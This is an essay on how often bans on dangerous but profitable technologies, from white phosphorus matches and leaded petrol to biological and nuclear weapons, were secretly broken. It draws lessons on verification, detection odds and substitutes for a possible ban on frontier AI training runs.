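# Bans on dangerous but profitable technologies, how often they were broken in secret, and what this means for a ban on frontier AI training

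## What counts as a ban and how secret breaches become known

States have often banned profitable or militarily useful technologies because they were dangerous or because many people thought them immoral. Poisonous matches, leaded petrol, gases that destroy the ozone layer, chemical and biological weapons, and the gene-editing of human embryos have all been banned somewhere at some time. National police and courts enforce some of these bans, while others rest on treaties between governments, which no higher authority can enforce. Wherever a banned technology remains valuable, someone can gain by using it secretly. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons but kept developing them. Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts, who is fairly hopeful about bans, concedes in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that this case is a problem for his view.

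This history is now relevant to proposals to ban frontier training runs, the computations that produce AI models at least as capable as the best existing ones. These runs are both profitable and militarily useful, because companies sell access to the resulting models and armed forces can use them for intelligence analysis or cyberattacks.

### The vocabulary of bans

A ban is a national or international legal rule that forbids making, holding or using a technology, either entirely or for stated purposes. A party is a state that has accepted a treaty. A party commits a secret breach when it violates the ban and hides the violation while claiming to comply, like a tenant who smokes in a no-smoking building and tells the landlord he has quit. An open violation also breaks the ban, but nobody has to discover it.

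Monitoring means collecting information about what parties do, and verification means using that information to judge whether a party complies. The arms control specialist Edward Ifft draws this distinction in *Witness for the Prosecution* and adds that popular usage often applies "verification" to both activities. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, also uses the word for both, defining verification as gathering and analysing information in order to reach a judgement. The distinction affected what inspection teams could report under the US–Soviet arms treaties. Ifft explains that they could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", because the judgement might need information from outside the place they had visited.

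A declaration is a party's own report of its sites, stocks or activities. An undeclared site is one that the party left out of that report. An on-site inspection is a visit by outside inspectors to a place where banned activity could occur. A challenge inspection is an on-site inspection that one party demands of another at short notice because it suspects a breach.

Dual-use items, which have both permitted and forbidden uses, make it hard to say where a breach begins. Ifft points out that every country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has the "capability" to make biological weapons, so accusing a country of having it establishes very little. Negotiators can also choose to ban only the final step, as in the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which forbids the explosion but not preparations for it. A count of secret breaches has to leave out violations that involve no deceit, such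 as when governments miss deadlines, submit incomplete data or fail to pay their contributions, or when officers in the field misunderstand their obligations.

### Which evidence to trust

Any count of breaches includes only those that somebody exposed. If historians know of ten breaches of a treaty, the true number may be twelve or a hundred, and the ten known cases do not indicate which. The detection lag, which is the time between the start of a breach and its discovery by others, can also be long. A breach that began five years ago may not be discovered for another fifteen, and until then it looks like compliance. Recent bans therefore tend to look better kept than old ones, whether or not they are. Scholars have also given noncompliance relatively little attention. The National Institute for Public Policy (2018), a US think tank, found hundreds of books and reports on the negotiation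 and verification of arms control treaties, fewer on compliance, and fewer still on why some leaders chose not to comply.

Governments sometimes treat the absence of an accusation as proof of good behaviour. The Carter administration said that the Soviet Union had complied with SALT I, the US–Soviet agreements of 1972 that limited strategic arms. A critic replied, in *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, that the Soviets counted as compliant only because Washington had never charged them with a violation. The critic was arguing against the next treaty and had no interest in being fair to the Soviets, but was right that a lack of charges does not prove compliance. Ifft recalls that some people during the Cold War were also too willing to mistake earthquakes for nuclear explosions and pipeline fires for attempts to blind satellites. A list of accusations would therefore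 include breaches that never happened and omit others that nobody noticed, so the kind of evidence behind each case matters.

The strongest evidence of a secret breach is a confession, or an archive opened after a change of regime. The people who ran the programme know what they did, and they wrote their memoranda without expecting foreigners to read them. A new government usually has less reason to protect its predecessor, but it may want to discredit it, so documents from the time deserve more weight than later speeches.

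Court findings rank next, because courts can compel witnesses to appear and companies to hand over documents, and the accused can contest the evidence. But a court rules only on the charge before it, and few courts can get evidence about a government's secret weapons work, so court findings mostly concern firms and individuals.

A physical measurement, such as a seismic signal or the concentration of a gas in the air, does not depend on anyone's honesty, so it can expose a violator who would never confess and whom no court could try. It ranks below a court finding because someone still has to establish what caused the reading and who was responsible, which can take a lot of work. The monitoring network for the nuclear test ban was designed to have 337 facilities that record seismic waves, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive particles. As Ifft describes, a data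 centre in Vienna offers expert analysis to states that cannot interpret the data themselves.

An accusation by a rival government is the weakest of the four, because the accuser often stands to gain and often keeps its proof secret. Krass wrote in a 1985 book on verification for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, that verification is so closely tied to military intelligence that most people will never be able to assess for themselves what the monitoring can and cannot detect. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, reviewed disputes under three treaties and concluded that the chances of resolving them often depended on political rather than technical considerations. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States promised UN inspectors incriminating information but did not provide it, and the alleged weapons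 of mass destruction were not found afterwards. Ifft infers that most of the world now finds respected international bodies more credible than any single country.

A rival's accusation may still be true, and it may be the earliest sign of a breach. It is more credible when documents or measurements support it. The same is true of insider disclosure, in which someone who took part in a breach or worked near it exposes it.

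### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose that 20 of 100 parties cheat, and that an inspection catches 60% of cheats and never accuses an honest party. Inspectors visit all 100. They expose 12 cheats and miss 8. The 80 honest parties pass as well, so 88 parties receive a clean result, and 8 of those 88, or about 9%, are cheating. For any one party, a clean result has lowered the chance of cheating from 20% to about 9%. If *p* is the share of parties that cheat and *d* the share of cheats that an inspection catches, then

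chance of cheating after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

| Parties that cheat | Cheats that an inspection catches | Chance of cheating after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 17% |
| 20% | 60% | 9% |
| 20% | 90% | 2% |
| 5% | 60% | 2% |
| 50% | 60% | 29% |

These figures are illustrations. For a real treaty, nobody knows *p*, because it can't be inferred from the breaches that were exposed, and inspectors can only estimate *d*. The table shows how much the answer depends on prior beliefs about the party. An inspection that finds nothing leaves little doubt about a trusted party, but if the party was thought as likely as not to cheat, the same result still leaves a chance of more than one in four that it is cheating.

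Repeated visits help less than they seem to, because a party that hid its work well enough for the first inspection can probably hide it from the second. A second clean inspection would cut the 9% to about 4% only if it had a 60% chance of catching each remaining cheat, independent of the first. Inspectors who return to a declared site also learn nothing about undeclared ones. If 10 of the 20 cheats work only at undeclared sites, they will be among the 90 parties with clean records even after inspectors catch all the others. The chance that a party with a clean record is cheating therefore never falls below 11%, however often inspectors visit the declared sites.

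The US official Paula DeSutter complained to Arms Control Today of "oversold on-site inspection", because inspection data cover only certain locations and times. Ifft argues that an international body may know enough to find a party in non-compliance but should be careful about certifying compliance, because its inspectors may have missed the relevant site, come at the wrong time or interviewed the wrong people. He also warns that anyone who takes this principle to extremes will never settle a case. UNIDIR notes the further danger that a cheat may welcome inspectors in order to claim a "clean bill of health".

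### Whether bans last

Writers who ask whether bans work have mostly studied how long they stay in force, which is a different question. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly reports about 40 large-scale prohibitions from a search of the last 1,000 years. He defines these as official injunctions against a specific technology at the level of a nation, culture or religious group. A few lasted for centuries, including a Ming Chinese ban on ships for exploration (three centuries) and an Italian ban on silk reeling (200 years). Most were much shorter, and he finds that they have grown shorter as technology has sped up. They were also local, and a technology that one country forbids thrives in another and later returns. Kelly concludes that prohibitions are "in effect postponements".

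Kelly's evidence that bans have become shorter is flawed because his chart of durations includes only bans that have ended. A ban that began 20 years before he drew the chart could appear in it only if it had lasted less than 20 years, while a ban from 1600 could appear with a length of centuries. The chart would therefore slope downwards even if bans had not become shorter. This objection applies less to his claim that bans are local. Kelly grants that whether bans work while they last is a much harder question.

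The legal scholar Matthijs Maas thinks such pessimism comes partly from what gets recorded and remembered. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he lists technologies that governments delayed, abandoned or never built despite their apparent promise: radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, Edward Teller's design for a 10-gigaton bomb, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. People remember new weapons and failed treaties, but a technology that was never built leaves little or no record. Even when there is a record, later readers tend to assume that the technology could never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it could have. Maas therefore considers his list an underestimate.

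Maas is probably right that restraint is hard to see, but we can't learn from unseen cases why it happened. He admits that in some instances decision-makers did judge the technology too costly or unworkable, and that in others the cause was institutional infighting or political instability. The two lists also disagree about how long Japan's ban on guns under the shoguns lasted. Kelly puts it at a century and Maas at 250 years. These histories are too imprecise to calculate an exact success rate from either list.

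AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* examines fewer cases in more depth. It collects situations in which an actor might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of downsides that would not directly affect them. Because the project selects cases in which someone held back, it can show how restraint comes about but not how common it is. Heninger investigated geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

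Geoengineering means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and its worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. There was no general ban, but until 2006 a taboo limited scientific journals to one or two papers on the subject a year. After the journal editor Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, the number rose above 50 by 2009. Scientists tried to run two outdoor experiments between 2010 and early 2023. Neither took place, because most climate scientists opposed the work, public funders followed their advice, and environmental groups campaigned against each proposal.

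Heninger's companion study of the same title found that some countries rejected nuclear power by law and others restrained it by other means. Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country closed its four plants by 1990. Germany decided to phase it out after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Closing half of Germany's plants added about $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and air pollution caused some 1,100 additional early deaths a year. The gain from avoided waste and accident risk was $0.2 billion. The United States never outlawed nuclear power, but its regulator tightened safety rules until reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and utilities almost stopped ordering them.

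In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Rick Korzekwa's 2023 summary of AI Impacts' project *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* suggests that such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Researchers ran the first covid challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines on ordinary evidence. Ethics boards have reason to be cautious, because people blame them when a trial they approved goes badly but rarely when they refuse one. The number of lives that earlier vaccines could have saved is uncertain. Korzekwa writes of many thousands, while the table in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives 100,000 to a million.

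The main weakness of the three cases, as Korzekwa acknowledges, is that most of the benefits would have gone to the public, and it is unclear how much any government or company could have kept. Giving up a benefit takes little restraint if the actor could not have collected it. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars to the world, but Heninger estimates its value to a single large country at closer to $10 billion a year.

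### Restraint without a ban

A state that obeys a ban has promised to give something up, and others rely on that promise. It may still want the technology, and if it cheats, it has to hide the work. A state that holds back without promising anything can change its mind in public, as the geoengineering researchers did after 2006, so nobody needs an inspector to find out. This kind of restraint is evidence about norms, costs and funding, but not about how the same actor would behave under a ban it wanted to escape. That would depend on what it could gain by cheating in secret.

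Maas's list mixes the two. Treaties ended the American weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, so they count as a case of a ban. A Soviet committee cancelled an early computer network without any treaty. English investors left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Among the AI Impacts cases, the legal rejections of nuclear power come closest to a ban that people were tempted to break, since the law forbade a technology that was still valuable. But they are a poor test of whether people obey a ban they could break in secret because, as Korzekwa observes of the United States, anyone who starts to build a nuclear power plant reveals it fairly early.

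## When secret cheating pays

A government or company that could build a banned technology out of sight has to weigh the prize against the risk of discovery. Suppose that an undetected breach is worth *G* to the cheat, that a detected one costs it *L*, and that *d* is the chance that others detect it. On average, cheating pays when

(1 − *d*)*G* > *dL*.

A ban deters a cheat only if the chance of being caught, *d*, is above *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the prize for cheating undetected and *L* is the penalty for being caught. With a prize of 100 and a penalty of 50, this threshold is 100/150, or about 67%.

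Discovery usually takes time, so a quick programme is less likely to be caught than a slow one. Arms control specialists use the term "breakout time" for the time between the decision to cheat and the forbidden result. If others have a 20% chance of detecting a programme in each year it runs, a five-year programme has a 33% chance of staying secret (0.8⁵) and a 67% chance of being detected, which is almost exactly at the threshold. A one-year programme has only a 20% chance of being detected, and the cheat can expect to gain 70.

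| Length of programme | Chance of detection | Average result for the cheat | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | +70 | 400 |
| 3 years | 49% | +27 | 105 |
| 5 years | 67% | −1 | 49 |
| 10 years | 89% | −34 | 12 |

As with repeated inspections, extra years raise the chance of detection less when some programmes are much better hidden than others. Suppose half are impossible to find and each of the rest has a 40% chance of being found each year. The average chance of detection in the first year is still 20%, but over five years it reaches only 46%, which makes cheating worthwhile again.

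The calculation also leaves out fear of the rival. A state that expects the other side to cheat may cheat first, even if it would have preferred that both comply. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that weak verification encourages this pre-emptive cheating, is less of a deterrent, and makes it harder to stop a cheat. Loss of reputation discourages cheating, because a state that breaks one treaty may find it harder to get others. This loss belongs in *L*, but nobody knows how to put a number on it. *L* also depends on whether other governments act on what they discover, and sometimes they do nothing.

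### Why states refuse inspectors

Letting inspectors in is the obvious way to raise the chance of detection. Arming consumed about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016, so rivals could save a great deal by agreeing to limits and verifying compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom do this in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*.

In their model, one state can arm in secret while another monitors it. In each period the secret effort succeeds with probability *s*. If it fails, the other side detects it with probability *m*. Either event ends the deal, since the new weapons reveal themselves, and the cheat loses *R*, the most that the deal could offer it for complying. Apart from the discounting of future gains, the state will comply if

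[*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*]*R* ≥ *sA* − *k*,

where *A* is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and *k* is the cost of trying to get them. To take invented numbers, let *A* be 100, *R* 20 and *k* 2. If the effort has a 10% chance of success per period, monitoring has to catch at least 33% of attempts. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, monitoring has to catch 88%. Coe and Vaynman reason in the same way that a country skilled in nuclear technology needs closer watching than an unskilled one. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating would change the balance of power less.

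If inspections reliably showed whether a state was arming and revealed nothing else, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Neither side would be militarily worse off than without a deal, and both would save the cost of an arms race. But inspectors who enter a base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two sides can't agree.

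The severity of the trade-off depends on what the ban covers and which country is inspected. To check a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, inspectors visit a few large plants that work slowly. If states could produce the material freely but not turn it into weapons, inspectors might need access to many military bases, where a small team could make a weapon quickly and pass the work off as tests of conventional explosives. An open society with civilian-owned plants has fewer secrets to lose than a closed one whose army runs them.

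Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three periods. By 1996, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States could not rely on its own intelligence instead, since Iraq had hidden most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure of Germany. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could monitor. During the Cold War, most US–Soviet agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor remotely with its own satellites and other sensors.

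This evidence comes largely from what officials said they feared, and a government that dislikes a treaty has reason to call inspections a security risk. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic hawks can block a treaty only because the trade-off rules out monitoring strict enough to satisfy them. Vaynman has since given politics a larger role. Her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues, according to New Books Network's summary, that leadership changes and social unrest can make rivals more willing to agree. In the 2019 model, monitoring can also miss cheating but never produces a false alarm, so the model understates the trouble that ambiguous evidence causes.

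### Which technologies are easiest to police

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces much of this difficulty to two features of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical form, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it between the two uses. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look like civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more integrated it is, the more unrelated secrets an inspector will see. Someone who checks a commercial factory for armed drones might also learn its trade secrets and how many military drones it could build in wartime.

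Low distinguishability raises the amount of monitoring that a ban needs, and high integration raises the price of allowing it.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with several kinds of monitoring | Warships: limits that each navy checked through its own intelligence |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: treaties with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, spacecraft since 1970: almost no treaties |

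Soviet missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The United States demanded inspections of both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviets kept their missiles in underground silos and launched larger, visibly different rockets into space. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed to limits. Military and civilian uses of satellites, however, became harder to separate. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s both armies and shipping companies depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed, and in one of them the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle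 among the banned weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, some of which changed category, for a total of 29 cases. Five fell into the worst group, the "dead zone". The only treaty in that group is the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had serious verification problems and was secretly broken by the Soviet Union. The pattern fits the theory well, but the same two scholars devised the categories and assigned the cases to them. They also studied whether states reached agreements and how they designed them, which is not the same as whether states kept them. They left out components such as microprocessors, most of which they would class as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. No treaty limits such components, but Vaynman and Volpe think states had little to gain from limiting them. The lack of treaties therefore doesn't show that verification would have failed.

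### Whether good compliance proves much

By the mid-1990s many scholars of international law had concluded that states usually keep their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. They blamed most lapses on vague wording, weak administration or unexpected social and economic change. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call this the managerial school, and object that states choose which treaties to sign. They compare these scholars to a school board official who finds that orchestras with 75% fewer rehearsals play no more wrong notes at concerts than others, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may have made so few mistakes because they switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play.

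They measure difficulty by the "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty leaves little to gain by cheating. If the gain is 5 rather than 100 and the penalty is still 50, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 67% to 9%, so even poor monitoring is enough. Downs and his co-authors give an example in which two countries start with tariffs of 100% and punish a violation by suspending their deal. Two periods of suspension are enough to protect a 5% tariff cut, but even permanent suspension can't protect a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty.

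The managerial school replies that retaliation is often a poor tool, because it can do more harm than the violation, hurt parties that complied and spoil later cooperation. Its members would rather make behaviour more transparent, since a state that expects to be discovered expects to gain less from cheating. That is true, but discovery without a penalty is a weak deterrent. If *L* is zero, the threshold rises to 100%, and only the wasted cost of the programme can discourage cheating. Secret breaches are a better reply to the selection objection, because a state that had signed only what it would have done anyway would have nothing to hide. Some states do sign treaties that they already intend to break or later want to. Downs and colleagues do not object to shallow treaties in themselves, but deny that a good record under them shows that deeper treaties would not need better enforcement.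 For bans on profitable technologies, the most informative cases are therefore those in which the parties still wanted what they had given up.

### How many people can keep a secret

Participants can expose a breach too, and a large programme has more people who might talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model of this in order to test popular conspiracy theories. If *N* people keep a secret for *t* years, and each has a yearly chance *r* of revealing it by accident or on purpose, then

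chance of a leak = 1 − e^(−*t*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*]).

His lowest estimate of *r* is about 4 in a million. For a programme of 30,000 people that lasts 15 years, this implies roughly 30,000 × 15 × 4/1,000,000 = 1.8 expected leaks. The chance of at least one leak is about 84% by this shortcut and 82% by the full formula. If only 1,000 people know the secret, the chance falls to 6%.

Grimes derived the rate from three American scandals, assuming that each had reached a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. They were the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. PRISM and Tuskegee gave rates of about 4 per million and the FBI case gave 245 per million, and three cases are too few to tell which rate is typical. At the FBI rate, a secret kept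 by 1,000 people would have about a 96% chance of leaking within 15 years, compared with 6% at the lower rate.

All three are also cases that somebody exposed. Suppose there had been ten programmes like PRISM, each with 30,000 people over six years, and nine were still secret. The rate would then be one leak in 1.8 million person-years, or about 0.6 per million, and the chance of a leak from the 15-year programme would drop from 84% to 22%. With the prize and penalty used earlier, an 84% chance would deter a cheat but a 22% chance would not. Grimes accepts that the choice of cases may bias his rate upwards but thinks his other assumptions more than make up for it. For example, he counted the agency's whole staff as conspirators, although far fewer people probably knew about PRISM. If only 300 did, each was about 100 times as likely to talk as he estimated. That higher rate can be applied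 to another programme only by counting just the people who know its secret.

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) disputes the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a conspiracy. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data, and two of the agency's employees also came forward. Little happened until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. The Tuskegee researchers even published their work in medical journals. Hagen wants to stop people from dismissing conspiracy theories out of hand, and some of his examples, such as alleged confessions to the Kennedy assassination, are weak. The surveillance case is much stronger, and it suggests that an insider without documents may not be able to expose a breach of a ban.

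A mathematical error in the paper matters less. nmrqip (2016), a commenter on the journal's website, noticed in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the formula fails when the number of conspirators changes over time. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed the error, and the results for a constant number of conspirators stand. The model is reasonable in predicting that leaks become more likely with more people and more years, but its percentages are too uncertain to plan a ban around.

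### The record of nuclear verification

Nuclear arms control is a more direct test, because its inspectors had real cheats to find. Baker reviewed three groups of agreements: those that stop further countries from getting nuclear weapons, those that limit American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and those that ban nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure. These systems detected all of the few known attempts at serious violations, such as the development of a banned type of missile. Earlier, weaker systems did worse. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first concentrated on sites that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Even so, all the weapons programmes involved were discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb.

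This record, too, includes only the violations that somebody noticed, and there are too few of them to show a high detection rate. A system with only a 50% chance of catching each violation would still catch three out of three one time in eight. The contrast between weak and strong systems is more informative because it shows where the weak ones failed. Baker also found that each of the strongest systems grew out of a weaker one. After Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, governments gave the IAEA much stronger powers.

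Baker's comparison depends on a judgement of which systems are strong. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tried to put numbers on this at a two-day research event run by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026. They scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on six features:

- the number of verification mechanisms
- how much access inspectors get
- whether the inspectors are independent
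- whether inspections are automatic
- provisions for national technical means
- how many phases of a weapon's life the monitoring covers

The highest scores went to three agreements between Washington and Moscow. START I (59) and New START (57) limited long-range nuclear arms, and the INF Treaty (54) banned intermediate-range missiles. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran scored 49 and the biological weapons treaty 19. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but with many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores mainly to the politics between the two superpowers, which had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other.

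The original scores have more decimal places than the method can support. The researchers chose the weights, and they gave the number of mechanisms as much weight as the depth of access, so a treaty with several weak mechanisms can outscore one with a single good one. Their online tool lets users change the weights and see how the ranking changes. The scores describe how negotiators designed the verification, and none of the six features measures whether it ever caught a cheat.

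## Bans eased by a substitute: poisonous matches and leaded petrol

A substitute deters cheating by reducing the gain from it, whereas inspections raise the chance of detection. A factory that earns almost as much from legal matches as from banned ones gains little by making the banned kind in secret, so even a small chance of being caught can deter it. Substitutes replaced both white phosphorus matches and leaded petrol. The leading match companies could sell the new product themselves, but the main producer of the lead additive had little to sell in its place and bribed officials to delay the change.

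### Phossy jaw and the factory rules

In 1830 the French chemist Charles Sauria put white phosphorus into match heads, which made them much easier to light. The matches were cheap and would light on any rough surface. But match workers breathed the fumes, usually for years, and some developed a disease called phossy jaw. *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks* (Emma Ward, 1926), a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes its course. Most medical writers thought the fumes entered through a decayed tooth. The gum swelled, teeth fell out, and parts of the jawbone died while pus drained through holes in the cheek. The infection could reach the brain and kill. Some workers fell ill two years after leaving the factory.

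Chemists had known since 1845 how to make red phosphorus, which is not poisonous. Matches that used it cost more and lit only on a specially prepared surface, but Finland still banned white phosphorus matches in 1872, and Denmark did so in 1874. Most governments tried to make the factories safer instead. Sweden's law of 1870 required separate, ventilated rooms and medical examinations every three months, and it limited workers to six months at a time in the most dangerous jobs. A later law cut the limit to one month. Swedish phosphorus-match factories still had 27 cases of poisoning among about 1,100 workers in 1901–05, and 6 among 600 in 1911–15. In Denmark, two hospitals had treated 11 cases in the five years before a survey of the industry. British investigators who reviewed the Danish record in 1899 knew of no case since the ban.

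Americans long believed they had no such problem. Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell* (2017) reprints the physician Alice Hamilton's recollection that medical men had assured her American match factories were too clean for the disease. In 1908 John Andrews showed her a report of more than 150 cases. Ward adds that the official investigation covered 15 of the country's 16 match factories and found that 65% of their workers were exposed to the fumes.

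### A new match and a treaty

In 1898 two French chemists, Sévène and Cahen, patented a match made with phosphorus sesquisulfide. It could strike anywhere and did not cause phossy jaw, so customers lost very little by switching. Bryant & May, a leading British manufacturer, bought the patent rights in 1900, according to the *Chronology of the global match industry*, and announced the next year that it would stop using white phosphorus. Parliament banned white phosphorus matches in 1908, and the ban took effect at the start of 1910, almost a decade after Bryant & May bought the rights to the substitute.

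In 1906 seven European governments signed a convention at Berne that prohibited the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. Others were slow to join, according to the entry *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. A government that joined later usually had five years before the treaty bound it.

| Party | Ratified or joined | Bound from |
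|---|---|---|
| Denmark, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Switzerland | 1907–08 | 1912 |
| Italy | 1910 | 1915 |
| United Kingdom | 1908 | 1913 |
| India | 1919 | 1924 |
| Sweden | 1920 | 1925 |
| Japan | 1921 | 1926 |
| China | 1923 | 1928 |

These dates can differ from those of national bans. Britain's ban came before the treaty bound it, and China prohibited white phosphorus in match factories in June 1925. Sweden forbade the sale of the matches in 1900 but did not forbid their manufacture until 1920. About 1,200 people there were still making them in 1906–10, presumably for export.

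The United States never joined. The Diamond Match Company held the American patent for the sesquisulfide match, so a ban would have left its competitors dependent on Diamond for permission to make the substitute. President Taft publicly asked the company to give up the patent, and it did so on 28 January 1911, according to Appalachian History. Smaller companies then had less reason to oppose or evade a ban. Diamond lost a possible monopoly but could still sell the new matches.

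### Policing the match instead of the factory

The US Congress used a tax to make white phosphorus matches unprofitable. *An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* (1912) set the rate at two cents per hundred matches, or ten cents on a box of 500. Manufacturers had to register, keep books, put a factory number on each package and attach a tax stamp. Anyone who defrauded the government of the tax could go to prison for up to three years and had to forfeit the factory, its machinery and its stock. Congress also banned imports of these matches starting in 1913 and exports starting in 1914. Every shipment of foreign matches needed a certificate from the government of the country of origin stating that they contained no white phosphorus.

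A factory rule is hard to enforce because breaking it leaves no trace in the product. A manager can turn on the fans when the inspector arrives and turn them off afterwards, and a buyer can't tell from a match whether its maker had a dental examination. British law in the 1890s required factories to report cases of phossy jaw, and in 1898 a court fined Bryant & May for systematic neglect. A ban on white phosphorus matches is easier to enforce because the matches themselves are evidence. An official can find an unstamped box in any shop and trace a numbered box to its factory. Chemists also soon developed a quick test that distinguished white phosphorus from the harmless forms, so customs officers could test a shipment at the port without visiting a factory in Japan or Sweden. A foreign official might sign a false certificate, but testing a sample can expose it. The import ban has lasted,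 and the certificate, now based on a chemical analysis, was still in the federal rules in January 2025, according to FindLaw.

Documented cases of illicit match-making are hard to find. Ward wrote in 1926 that nobody in the United States made poisonous matches any more. She had reason to notice if they did, because she was investigating recent cases of phossy jaw, which she traced to fireworks and the production of phosphorus itself. But she could easily have missed a small workshop. At the Swedish rate for 1911–15, about 10 cases per thousand workers in five years, a secret workshop with 20 workers would have had only a one-in-five chance of a case in that time. Its owner would have struggled to make much money, though, because matches were so cheap that a business had to sell huge numbers of them openly to be profitable.

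Much less is known about compliance in Asia. A study that Ward cites found about 40 cases among perhaps 15,000 Chinese match workers shortly before China's ban. Its author thought the true number was much higher, because doctors missed the disease and sick workers went home to the countryside. Ward had no case numbers for Japan, even from before its ban. The evidence of good compliance with the match bans therefore comes mainly from Europe and the United States.

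Fireworks makers, unlike match makers, had no ready substitute for white phosphorus. The tax covered only matches, and three American companies went on using white phosphorus in a popular noise-making toy. Their phosphorus departments employed 71 people, and 14 employees of the three factories had developed phossy jaw, and two of them had died. One manufacturer told the government in 1925 that he wanted a federal ban but could not afford to stop while his competitors continued. The companies were breaking no ban and were looking for a safer ingredient, but concern about the danger had not been enough to make them give up the product.

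### How leaded petrol ended

In 1921, General Motors chemists discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped "knock", the uneven burning of fuel that can wreck an engine. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), 11 workers at factories making the additive soon died. By the 1970s almost all petrol contained lead. In 1979 the paediatrician Herbert Needleman linked lead in schoolchildren's teeth to lower IQ and behavioural problems, and over the next two decades Japan, Germany, the United States and dozens of other countries stopped using leaded petrol. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) dates the bans in most high-income countries to the 1980s or earlier, but Britain did not ban it until 2000.

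Refineries could make petrol with enough octane without lead, although some needed new equipment. Drivers whose cars had catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust, also had a reason to prefer unleaded petrol, because a single tank of leaded petrol can destroy a converter. Owners of older cars had no such reason. UNEP and its partners began a campaign to end leaded petrol in 2002, when 117 countries still used it. They published a study to refute the belief that unleaded petrol damages engines, paid for blood tests in Ghana and Kenya, and helped African refineries to convert. If a local refinery refused to convert, they urged the government to import unleaded petrol. All of sub-Saharan Africa had switched by 2006.

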